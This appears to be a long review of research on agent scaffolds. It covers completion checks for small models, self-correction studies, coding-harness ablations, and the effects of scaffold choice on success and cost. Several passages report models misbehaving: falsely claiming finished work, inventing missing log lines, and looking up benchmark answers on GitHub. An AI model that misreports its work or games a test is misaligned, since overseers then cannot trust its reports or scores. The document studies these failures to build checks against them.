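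Qian and colleagues reply that finding such rules isn't cheating, because discovering the structure of a task is part of what makes a good builder. They are right for a company with thousands of similar questions to answer, and code is also cheaper to run than a model. But the test questions came from the same four benchmarks as the examples, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the rules would still work if the questions were worded differently. Rules can also fail badly. In one configuration, three repeats of the same build differed by as much as 0.201, and the researchers traced the largest spreads to deterministic solvers, where one faulty rule can affect more than a thousand questions.

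Code explains only part of the gains. On MuMA-ToM, code answered only about 36% of the questions, yet Opus 4.7 at its highest effort still raised the average score from 0.469 to 0.876. Some of that gain must come from better prompts and clearer inputs for the model. Most of the remaining errors occur where rules are hard to write. For the eight strongest scaffolds, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 0.999 on plain factual questions to 0.700 on questions about beliefs nested four deep.

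### Making the model finish

Small models often fail to finish longer tasks. They report that a document is ready when no file exists, or repeat one action until time runs out. This doesn't happen with multiple-choice questions, where a model always finishes even if its answer is wrong. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models of one to nine billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a personal computer. Most of the evidence concerns models of two and four billion parameters.

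The scaffold's completion checks run when the model states that it has finished. Code rejects the statement if the model has done no work, the project's tests fail, the summary mentions files that aren't in the folder, or the plan has unfinished steps. The scaffold then tells the model what to do next. Two other measures use only text. One reminds the model to update the to-do list, and the other shows it the original task again.

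Repetition detection compares each tool call with earlier ones by tool name and arguments. After five consecutive calls to one tool, the scaffold adds a warning to the prompt. After eight, it disables that tool for the rest of the task if four of the calls are identical. Before this rule existed, one run produced 156 identical calls and no files. A model that alternates between two tools can still escape detection.

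The third group of mechanisms saves context. Mingbird loads only the tool descriptions that the task seems to need, instead of describing every tool at the start. This matters on slow hardware. On the test machine, the 2-billion-parameter model spent 33.6 seconds on every turn processing a prompt that described 256 tools.

Wang and Huang measured the effect of the completion checks by switching them off. They ran the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on 18 tasks not used in development, three times per task in each of three settings, for a total of 162 runs. A fixed program scored the resulting files from 0 to 1.

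| Setting | Mean score |
|---|---|
| All six completion measures | 0.861 |
| Four code checks off | 0.755 |
| To-do reminder also off, leaving only the second showing of the task | 0.710 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is 0.152, with a 95% interval from 0.064 to 0.246. The four code checks account for 0.106 of it, and the reminder accounts for 0.045, which could be due to chance. This comparison is better evidence than the technique comparisons in the theory-of-mind study, because the model, prompt, tools and tasks stayed the same and only the completion measures changed.

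Telling the model to check its work did not bring three rival scaffolds close to Mingbird's score. Wang and Huang added an instruction to re-read the task, verify every required file and continue if anything was missing. They gave it to Mingbird, goose (an open-source agent from the company Block), opencode (a coding agent for the terminal) and agent-mini (a loop of about 3,000 lines). Mingbird's score fell from 0.845 to 0.801 and goose's from 0.327 to 0.281, so Mingbird's lead over goose hardly changed. The score rose from 0.254 to 0.308 for agent-mini and stayed at 0.029 for opencode.

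That control is weaker than it looks, because each task ran only once per setting and the 95% interval for the change in Mingbird's lead over goose runs from about −0.15 to +0.16. The rivals also differ from Mingbird in many ways, so one sentence was unlikely to close a gap of 0.5. The ablation gives more direct evidence, since its weakest setting already shows the model the task again before it finishes, and the other completion measures still add 0.152.

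The evidence for Mingbird's other mechanisms is thin. Wang and Huang wrote ten small tasks, each designed to trigger a particular mechanism. Repetition detection intervened, but the average score was 0.667 both with and without it. With six runs in each setting, only a very large effect would have shown up.

Another mechanism, which saves context by keeping only the last 2,500 characters of a long log, lowered the score on one task. The three error lines the model needed came earlier in the log, and the model invented three plausible ones instead. It scored 0.35, compared with 1.00 when it had the full output. Saving context can remove facts the task depends on, and TaskGround has the same risk when it cuts down a map.

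### Mingbird against other scaffolds

In the main comparison, Wang and Huang ran all four scaffolds with four models on 18 tasks, making 288 runs. The tasks included fixing a bug, cleaning a dataset and writing a literature review. These are the mean scores:

| Model size | Mingbird | goose | opencode | agent-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.821 | 0.271 | 0.017 | 0.247 |
| 4B | 0.876 | 0.801 | 0.465 | 0.706 |
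| 12B | 0.906 | 0.772 | 0.539 | 0.576 |
| 35B | 0.941 | 0.679 | 0.896 | 0.092 |
| All four models | 0.886 | 0.631 | 0.479 | 0.405 |

The same two people built the winning scaffold, wrote the tasks and designed the scoring. They also tuned the repetition rule on one of the 18 tasks. When they repeated the comparison with the 2B model on the 18 tasks from the ablation, Mingbird kept a similar lead, so tuning to particular tasks is probably not the main explanation. But the same two people also wrote the new tasks, following the same design.

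With the 2B model, 53 of the rival scaffolds' 54 runs ended within two minutes, though the time limit was at least 90 minutes, and 31 scored zero. Across all four models, opencode never called a tool in 21 of its 72 runs. Wang and Huang treat agent-mini's result with the 35B model as a failure to connect the two properly. The rival scaffolds were designed for large cloud models, and the test ran small models on Windows. The table is useful to someone choosing a scaffold for a Windows laptop, but some of the gap probably reflects poor compatibility more than a lack of good mechanisms.

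The completion measures explain only part of Mingbird's lead over goose. They added 0.152, while the lead with the 2B model was 0.55, although the two figures come from different tasks and different versions of the software. With the 4B model, the lead was 0.07, small enough to be due to chance.

Mingbird's advantage looks more modest on τ²-bench, an outside benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customers and the scorer checks the final state of a database. Using Qwen3.5-4B, Mingbird solved 75.6% of the retail and airline tasks, compared with 69.5% for the benchmark's own simple agent and 56.1% for opencode. Its lead over opencode is solid, but the 6.1-point lead over the simple agent could be chance. The simple agent also lacked Mingbird's warning against repeated calls and its repair step for badly formatted ones.

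### Can a model check its own work?

A completion check needs a condition that code can test, and many tasks don't have one. For example, code can't test whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. For such tasks, the model can instead review its own answer and try again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information.

Early results on self-correction were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer, and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options on that test often sound relevant, so a request to reconsider may have pushed the model towards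 one of them.

Huang and colleagues traced the gains reported in some earlier papers to scaffolds that used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Such a loop never changes an answer that is already right, so it can't lower the score. GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the common-sense test this way, but it judged poorly which answers to change when it had to decide for itself.

The same researchers also compared two ways of using extra model calls on mathematics problems. With nine GPT-3.5 responses per problem, a debate between several copies of the model scored 83.0%, while a simple majority vote among independent responses scored 88.2%. A fair test of self-correction therefore has to compare it with other uses of the same number of calls, as well as with a single answer.

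*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available or after large-scale fine-tuning. A training-free scaffold can't use fine-tuning, but Mingbird's code checks do provide outside feedback.

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and that year's blanket conclusion no longer holds. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on tasks including SAT puzzles, which ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula; BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems; and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of expert-level questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after self-correction, using the multiple-choice parts of BBEH and HLE.

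| Model | SAT | BBEH | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro; 2.5 Pro for HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The largest gains are on SAT, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction changed at most 2.1% of SAT answers from right to wrong. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so self-correction produced no net gain. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score dropped.

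Self-correction thus helps most where answers are easy to check, but a few lines of code can check a SAT solution perfectly with very little compute. The HLE gains are more interesting because no simple program can check those answers. However, Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with voting, so extra calls of any kind might have brought similar gains.

Other recent findings on self-correction are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction produced sizeable gains with or without outside sources, but the gains were steadier with them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some of the best models still struggle without outside feedback. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models. In the theory-of-mind study, the seven scaffolds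 with a model-based verification step averaged 0.679, compared with 0.775 for the other 50, though weaker builders may have been more likely to add such a step.

Part of the difficulty is that models treat their own text differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message, and measured a "blind spot":

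blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means the model corrects both equally well, and 100% means it never corrects itself. The average over 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the open models' average by 89.3%.

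This suggests that a scaffold could present a model's answer to it as if the user had written it. But Tsui had planted most of these errors. When the models' own natural mistakes appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Adding "Wait" is also impractical with most commercial models, because they don't let a scaffold insert text into an unfinished answer.

Code is therefore better than a model at checking whether a job is finished, wherever someone can write down what a finished job looks like. In the main comparison, Mingbird rejected at least one claim of completion in 40 of its 72 runs, and 20 of those 40 runs went on to produce every required file. But code tests only the written condition, so a check that a file exists doesn't show whether its contents are good. A model's review may still help with that, provided someone measures how many good answers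 it spoils.

### Context, plans and tools in coding agents

Components are easier to test one by one in coding agents, because a project's tests show whether a repair worked. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a ReAct-style loop and varied how it handled context, planning and tools. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on the 500 repairs of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran each setting once per task.

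Context management had the largest effect, but only when the context window was small. With a window of 32,000 tokens and no management, most runs ended because the window filled up. Shortening or summarising old material raised success on SWE-bench by an average of 35.7 points. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.7 points. The cheapest method overall was to replace old tool outputs with short stubs, then ask the model for a summary only if that didn't free enough space.

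Fan and colleagues also gave models a tool for retrieving what the scaffold had removed. The tool didn't raise success, and in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, no model ever used it. Such a tool may not solve the problem of Mingbird's missing error lines, because a scaffold can't rely on a model to notice that something is missing.

The planning component was a task list that the model updated and the scaffold showed to it on every turn. For the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, the list raised success on SWE-bench from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without it, 68.6% of that model's runs ended before it had edited any files. The other three models did slightly worse with the list, but the differences could be due to chance. However, the list cut costs on SWE-bench by about 30% for Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral Medium 3.5, mainly because they spent fewer turns re-checking finished work.

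The tool comparison tested a full set, with separate functions for reading, searching and editing files, against bash alone, the standard program for typing commands to a computer. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the full set on the left of each arrow.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 → 10.2 | 13.5 → 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 → 42.4 | 28.1 → 23.6 |
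| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 → 69.4 | 44.9 → 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 → 45.4 | 37.1 → 43.8 |

Nemotron-3 550B did better when bash was its only tool. Its cost per SWE-bench task fell from $2.33 to $1.11 because it combined several operations into one command. The 30B model kept calling tools that had been removed, and 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended that way. Mistral's model lost 23 points on SWE-bench, where it normally relies on the file tools. It seemed to do better on Terminal-Bench, where it already uses bash for most actions, but that gain and the 550B model's gain on the same benchmark could both be due to chance.

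Removing the tools also removed some automatic checks. The full tool set blocked edits to files the model hadn't read and reported syntax errors after each edit, while the bash-only setting did neither. Losing these checks may partly explain the drop for the weaker models, but the experiment can't separate this effect from that of losing the tools themselves.

These results help explain how mini-SWE-agent does so well with a single bash tool. They also show that this design suits only models that are already good with bash. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a compromise in which the coding scaffold contains fifteen tools but typically gives a model two, one for running bash commands and one for editing files.

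## How much do success and cost change when the scaffold changes?

Published figures on how much scaffolds matter seem to conflict because they come from different comparisons. Compared with direct prompting, a scaffold can raise success by tens of points, as TaskGround did. Replacing one mature scaffold with another while keeping the same model often changes success by only a few points.

Coding agents gain more from a basic tool loop than from a larger scaffold because a model prompted directly can't open a file or run a test. Almost any loop with a bash tool therefore adds a great deal, and a larger scaffold can only improve on the tasks that loop still fails.

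### Large and small figures

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models and found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. *MASEval* (2026) reports a gap of 30.9 points between two libraries for building agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 on a set of travel tasks with smolagents and 59.5 with LlamaIndex.

Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOrgBench*, found much smaller effects when they ran nine models under five scaffolds on 150 tasks that involve sorting records into folders. The best and worst models were 27 points apart on average. Averaged over the models, no scaffold changed the score by as much as 1 point.

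These results conflict less than they seem to, because the gaps of 28 and 31 points are extreme cases picked from many comparisons, while the figure from Ou and colleagues is an average. Individual models in their data also varied by more than that average. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 5.3 points higher under its best scaffold than under its worst.

Scores also depend on how well a scaffold is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison of five scaffolds in which one model's scores differed by 27.4 points. One of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A large spread may therefore reflect how carefully each scaffold was connected. Mingbird's comparison with opencode had the same problem.

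Chance also makes scaffolds hard to compare, because a model makes different choices each time it attempts a task, even in the same scaffold. Liu and Han also cite ten repeated runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified, in which scores differed by up to 6 points. Most published comparisons include only one run of each combination, so a gap of a few points may have nothing to do with the scaffold.

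### Reruns as a control

To separate the scaffold's effect from run-to-run variation, Liu and Han ran seven models in three production scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. If switching scaffolds changes the results no more than a rerun does, the difference is no evidence that one scaffold is better.

For the main comparison, the researchers split 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified into two sets. The hard set contains the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take an engineer an hour or more. The large set contains the other 447, of which the researchers could score 445. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four attempted the large one. The agents had no internet access because, in earlier runs with it, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the real fix on GitHub in 312 of 439 trials.

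This table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each combination solved. Where there are several numbers, the later ones are reruns.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
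| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

Each of the three scaffolds scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for the highest score with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven, Claude Code was 0.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 points ahead of OpenCode, differences that could easily be due to chance. A single run can also mislead. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three scaffolds solved 24 in the second.

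Similar totals can hide changes in which tasks a model solves, so Liu and Han also measured the flip rate of each pair of runs:

flip rate = (*b* + *c*) ÷ *n*

Here *b* is the number of tasks solved only in the first run, *c* the number solved only in the second, and *n* the number scored in both. On the hard set, the median flip rate was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of scaffold and 26% for a change of model. The files that the agents edited followed the same pattern. Their overlap (1 means identical sets of files) was 0.80 after a rerun, 0.79 after a change of scaffold and 0.74 after a change of model.

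Equal flip rates don't prove that two scaffolds are equally good. If 13 of 100 tasks flip, they could split 7 to 6, a difference of 1 point, or 9 to 4, a difference of 5 points. The flip rate shows how much random variation there is, but readers need the direction of the flips to tell whether one scaffold is ahead.

Liu and Han also looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably solves and another doesn't. With the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which exactly one scaffold of a pair solved the task in each of two runs. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in seven. This split is about what chance would produce, though a test with 12 cases could miss a moderate effect.

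### Why 45 tasks are too few

If scaffold A's success rate is 9 percentage points higher than scaffold B's, a statistical test of that difference uses only the tasks that one solves and the other fails, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't show which is better. In Liu and Han's first round of runs, two scaffolds had different results on about 14% of the hard tasks.

With 45 tasks, that makes about 6 disagreements. A lead of 9 points is 4 tasks, so A wins 5 of the disagreements and B wins 1. If the two scaffolds were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be:

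2 × (1 + 6) ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 0.22

That is far above 0.05, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Even if A won all six and led by 13 points, the probability would be 2 ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 0.03, just below the threshold.

With 445 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, the two scaffolds would disagree on about 62 tasks. A 9-point lead would then be 40 tasks, with A winning 51 of the disagreements and B winning 11. Equally good scaffolds would produce such a split less than once in a million comparisons. Even a split of 40 to 22, a lead of 4 points, would pass the threshold.

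A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Observed leads vary around the true lead, so the true lead must be somewhat larger than the threshold for a test to detect it reliably. Liu and Han calculate that a single comparison on the large set detects a true difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. On the hard set, it detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

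These figures are based on the scaffolds disagreeing on about 14% of tasks. If one scaffold broke down on half of the tasks, they would disagree far more often, and 45 tasks would be more than enough to detect the problem. A small test is therefore enough to confirm a gain of 40 points over direct prompting, but not to rank two mature scaffolds.

### How far apart the scaffolds are

The next table gives the differences on the large set, in points, with 90% intervals in brackets. A positive number means the first-named scaffold did better. The row for Claude Opus 5.5 covers 391 tasks.

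| Model | Claude Code − mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code − OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent − OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

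Eight of the twelve intervals lie entirely within 5 points of zero, so a larger difference is unlikely in those comparisons. The other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code adds the most text to every model call and mini-SWE-agent adds the least. The interval for this average excludes a difference of more than 2 points.

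A 2-point difference in success rate can still matter when a model solves nearly every task. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 27 of the 391 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 19 in Claude Code. If that gap is real, switching to Claude Code prevents almost a third of the failures, but the gap isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The clearest exception is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds, apparently because of how OpenCode handles responses that reach a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs. The evidence for this lead is weaker because it is the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks, and the largest of many noisy estimates usually exaggerates the true effect. On the large set, the same two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with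 that model.

A single run can be misleading even on the large set. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best and worst of the three scaffolds were no more than 0.2 points apart. When they repeated the test, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two other kinds of work, with two runs per scaffold. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals excluded a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. This suggests that the results aren't limited to software repair, but only one model was tested on these tasks.

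### What a scaffold does to the bill

Changing the scaffold often affects cost more than success. This table gives the average cost per attempt in the same study, at the providers' list prices. The figures for GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview are from the first run, and those for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are the average of two runs.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
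|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard set (yuan) | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview, hard set (yuan) | 2.86 | 4.13 | 2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard set (yuan) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard set (yuan) | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, large set (yuan) | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard set (US dollars) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.08 |

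The ratio for GLM-5.3-Flash rose to 4.0 in the second run. Over both runs, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, too small a difference to rule out chance.

Most of the cost comes from text that the scaffold sends again and again. Each call to the model includes a preamble of instructions and tool descriptions, followed by everything that has happened so far. If the preamble is *P* tokens long and each step adds *g* tokens to the history, the input over *N* steps is roughly:

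*N* × *P* + *g* × *N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a scaffold with a short preamble can still use many input tokens. Claude Code's preamble is about 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's is about 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps, each adding about 1,040 tokens, while Claude Code averaged 104 steps, each adding about 1,310. The formula gives about 10.3 million input tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.7 million for Claude Code. Liu and Han also found that mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with this model.

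Providers charge less for repeated input because they can reuse work they have already done on it. Repeated input costs 29% of the normal price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A scaffold that uses twice as many tokens as another therefore doesn't necessarily cost twice as much.

More engineering can also raise cost without a visible gain in success. In a side test on the 45 tasks of the hard set, Claude Opus 5 solved 34 in a year-old release of Claude Code and 35 or 36 in a current one. The old release cost 44% as much per attempt, largely because it didn't turn on extended reasoning by default. A test this small can't rule out a real gain of several points, but Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found no significant gain in success while token use nearly doubled.

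Under a spending limit, scaffolds that cost more to run can solve fewer tasks. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the large set, all three scaffolds solved about 83% of tasks. When Liu and Han counted every attempt that wrote more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure, the success rates fell to 53.5% for Claude Code, 49.2% for OpenCode and 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent. They applied this limit after the run, and an agent that knew about it might have finished sooner.

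Vats and Golev (2026) found a much larger cost difference in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once in each of three scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen, Goose solved 48% of tasks and the other two solved 50%. With MiniMax, Goose solved 38% and the other two solved 46%. The largest gap, 8 points, is four tasks in a single run, so a rerun might erase it. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million, about 40 times as many.

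That ratio is probably an artefact of how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's count averages only about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent that sends its instructions, tool descriptions and history at every turn needs far more than 750, so Goose's count probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in accounting as a possible cause but treat the ratio as robust. For OpenHands and OpenCode, whose tokens they counted in the same way, the ratio is between 1.4 and 1.8.

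### Shares of variance

Some researchers measure a scaffold's effect as the share of variance in results associated with the choice of scaffold. That share ranges from almost nothing to more than the share associated with the choice of model, partly because researchers calculate it from different quantities.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, produced one of the lowest. They repaired a benchmark of long software tasks and then used its 642 tasks to test three open-weight models in three scaffolds. The success rates, in per cent, were:

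| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Differences between tasks explained 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. The model explained 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold 0.4%. The other 65% includes both chance and the effect of some tasks suiting a particular pairing of model and scaffold. These can't be separated because each pairing has only one counted attempt per task.

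The 0.3% understates how much the scaffold can matter. Inkling's solve rate was 7.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet that gap accounts for only about 1.3% of the variance in Inkling's results across those two scaffolds. When each attempt is scored as 0 or 1, most of the variance comes from differences between single attempts, so even a useful improvement accounts for a small share of it. The model's share is small for the same reason, and also because all three models solve most of the tasks.

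The pattern in token use resembles the one in the rerun study. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in every scaffold. The typical failed attempt wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the typical successful one.

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) found that the scaffold explained a much larger share of the variance. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model explained 58% of the variance, the scaffold 12%, the specific pairing of model and scaffold another 12%, and differences between reruns the remaining 18%.

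These percentages aren't comparable with those of Dan and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues first averaged each run's results over all tasks of one kind. Averaging removes the differences between those tasks and shrinks the effect of chance, so the model and the scaffold account for more of the remaining variation.

In some of this work, however, the scaffold mattered more. On questions about long patient histories, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.36 in ZeroClaw and 0.80 in Claude Code. Much of the difference came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. Wang and colleagues measured the share of attempts with a usable answer on two kinds of task, and it differed between scaffolds by up to 0.54. On questions that a model had answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. Mingbird's completion checks addressed the same failure to finish in smaller models, which suggests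 that changing the scaffold helps most when a model often fails in this way.

### The leaderboard analysis

By contrast, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in *Just a Wrapper?* that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price-performance than models did. They used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost on benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and other areas.

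They began with an equation that predicts accuracy from the price of a run and the benchmark:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *k* × ln(price) + an adjustment for the benchmark

Here *p* is accuracy, and *a* and *k* are numbers fitted to the data. The left-hand side stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. This equation explained about 52% of the variation, after a correction for the number of terms. Adding an adjustment for each scaffold improved the prediction more than adding one for each model.

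Because the equation controls for price, its result is about value for money. Stronger models usually cost more, so the price term absorbs much of their advantage. If an expensive model scores 60% and a cheap one scores 40%, and both scores are typical for what the runs cost, the equation attributes the whole gap to price and none of it to the choice of model. But if a scaffold achieves the same accuracy for less money, the equation attributes that whole advantage to the scaffold. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that mature scaffolds solve similar numbers of tasks at different costs.

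The equation also fits scaffolds more flexibly than models. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold's adjustment can fit that benchmark closely. A model tested on several benchmarks gets a single adjustment for all of them, even if it is good at coding and poor at browsing. This probably makes scaffolds look more important than they would if every scaffold had run on every benchmark.

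The measured effect also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compare specialist scaffolds, designed for a particular benchmark, with one general-purpose scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Most of the specialist scaffolds improved accuracy, though some used many more tokens. Liu and Han compared three products that were all suitable for repairing software, so one was less likely to stand out. The general-purpose scaffold in the leaderboard comparison is itself far from direct prompting, because it can already search the web and run code. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the scaffolds would look "comparatively amazing" against a baseline that had no tools.

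They report that a specialist scaffold can sometimes reach the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, a saving they compare with roughly two years of progress in the price of running models. This figure describes the strongest cases and compares each scaffold's best combinations of cost and accuracy, which may involve different models. They call the analysis a first pass, and Claude Opus carried it out under their guidance. The analysis is good evidence that an unsuitable scaffold can waste a lot of money, but someone choosing between two established coding agents should expect a difference closer to the one Liu and Han measured, from almost nothing to about fourfold.

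## Do stronger models gain less from scaffolds?

A scaffold can raise a model's score by no more than the share of tasks the model fails without it. A model that already solves 95% of its tasks can gain at most 5 percentage points. Stronger models therefore usually gain fewer points from scaffolds. The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds also fix a smaller share of stronger models' failures.

Part of the confusion comes from how researchers measure the effect. Some measure the gain over direct prompting, while others measure the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold. A model can have a large gap just because it works badly with one scaffold.

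### Room to improve

The clearest evidence that weaker models gain more comes from the theory-of-mind study, in which one model writes a scaffold for another. Qian and colleagues had five builder models write scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash, three times each. GPT-5.4-mini, which was much the weaker of the two with direct prompting, improved its average score from 0.488 to 0.750, a gain of 0.262. Gemini-3.5-flash improved from 0.761 to 0.871, a gain of 0.110. GPT-5.4-mini gained more than Gemini-3.5-flash with all five builders.

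The scores by benchmark, averaged over the builders, show where the difference arose:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini, direct prompting | Gemini-3.5-flash, direct prompting | GPT-5.4-mini, gain | Gemini-3.5-flash, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.50 | 0.49 | +0.39 | +0.42 |
| Hi-ToM | 0.57 | 0.82 | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| MMToM-QA | 0.41 | 0.75 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.47 | 0.98 | +0.24 | −0.02 |

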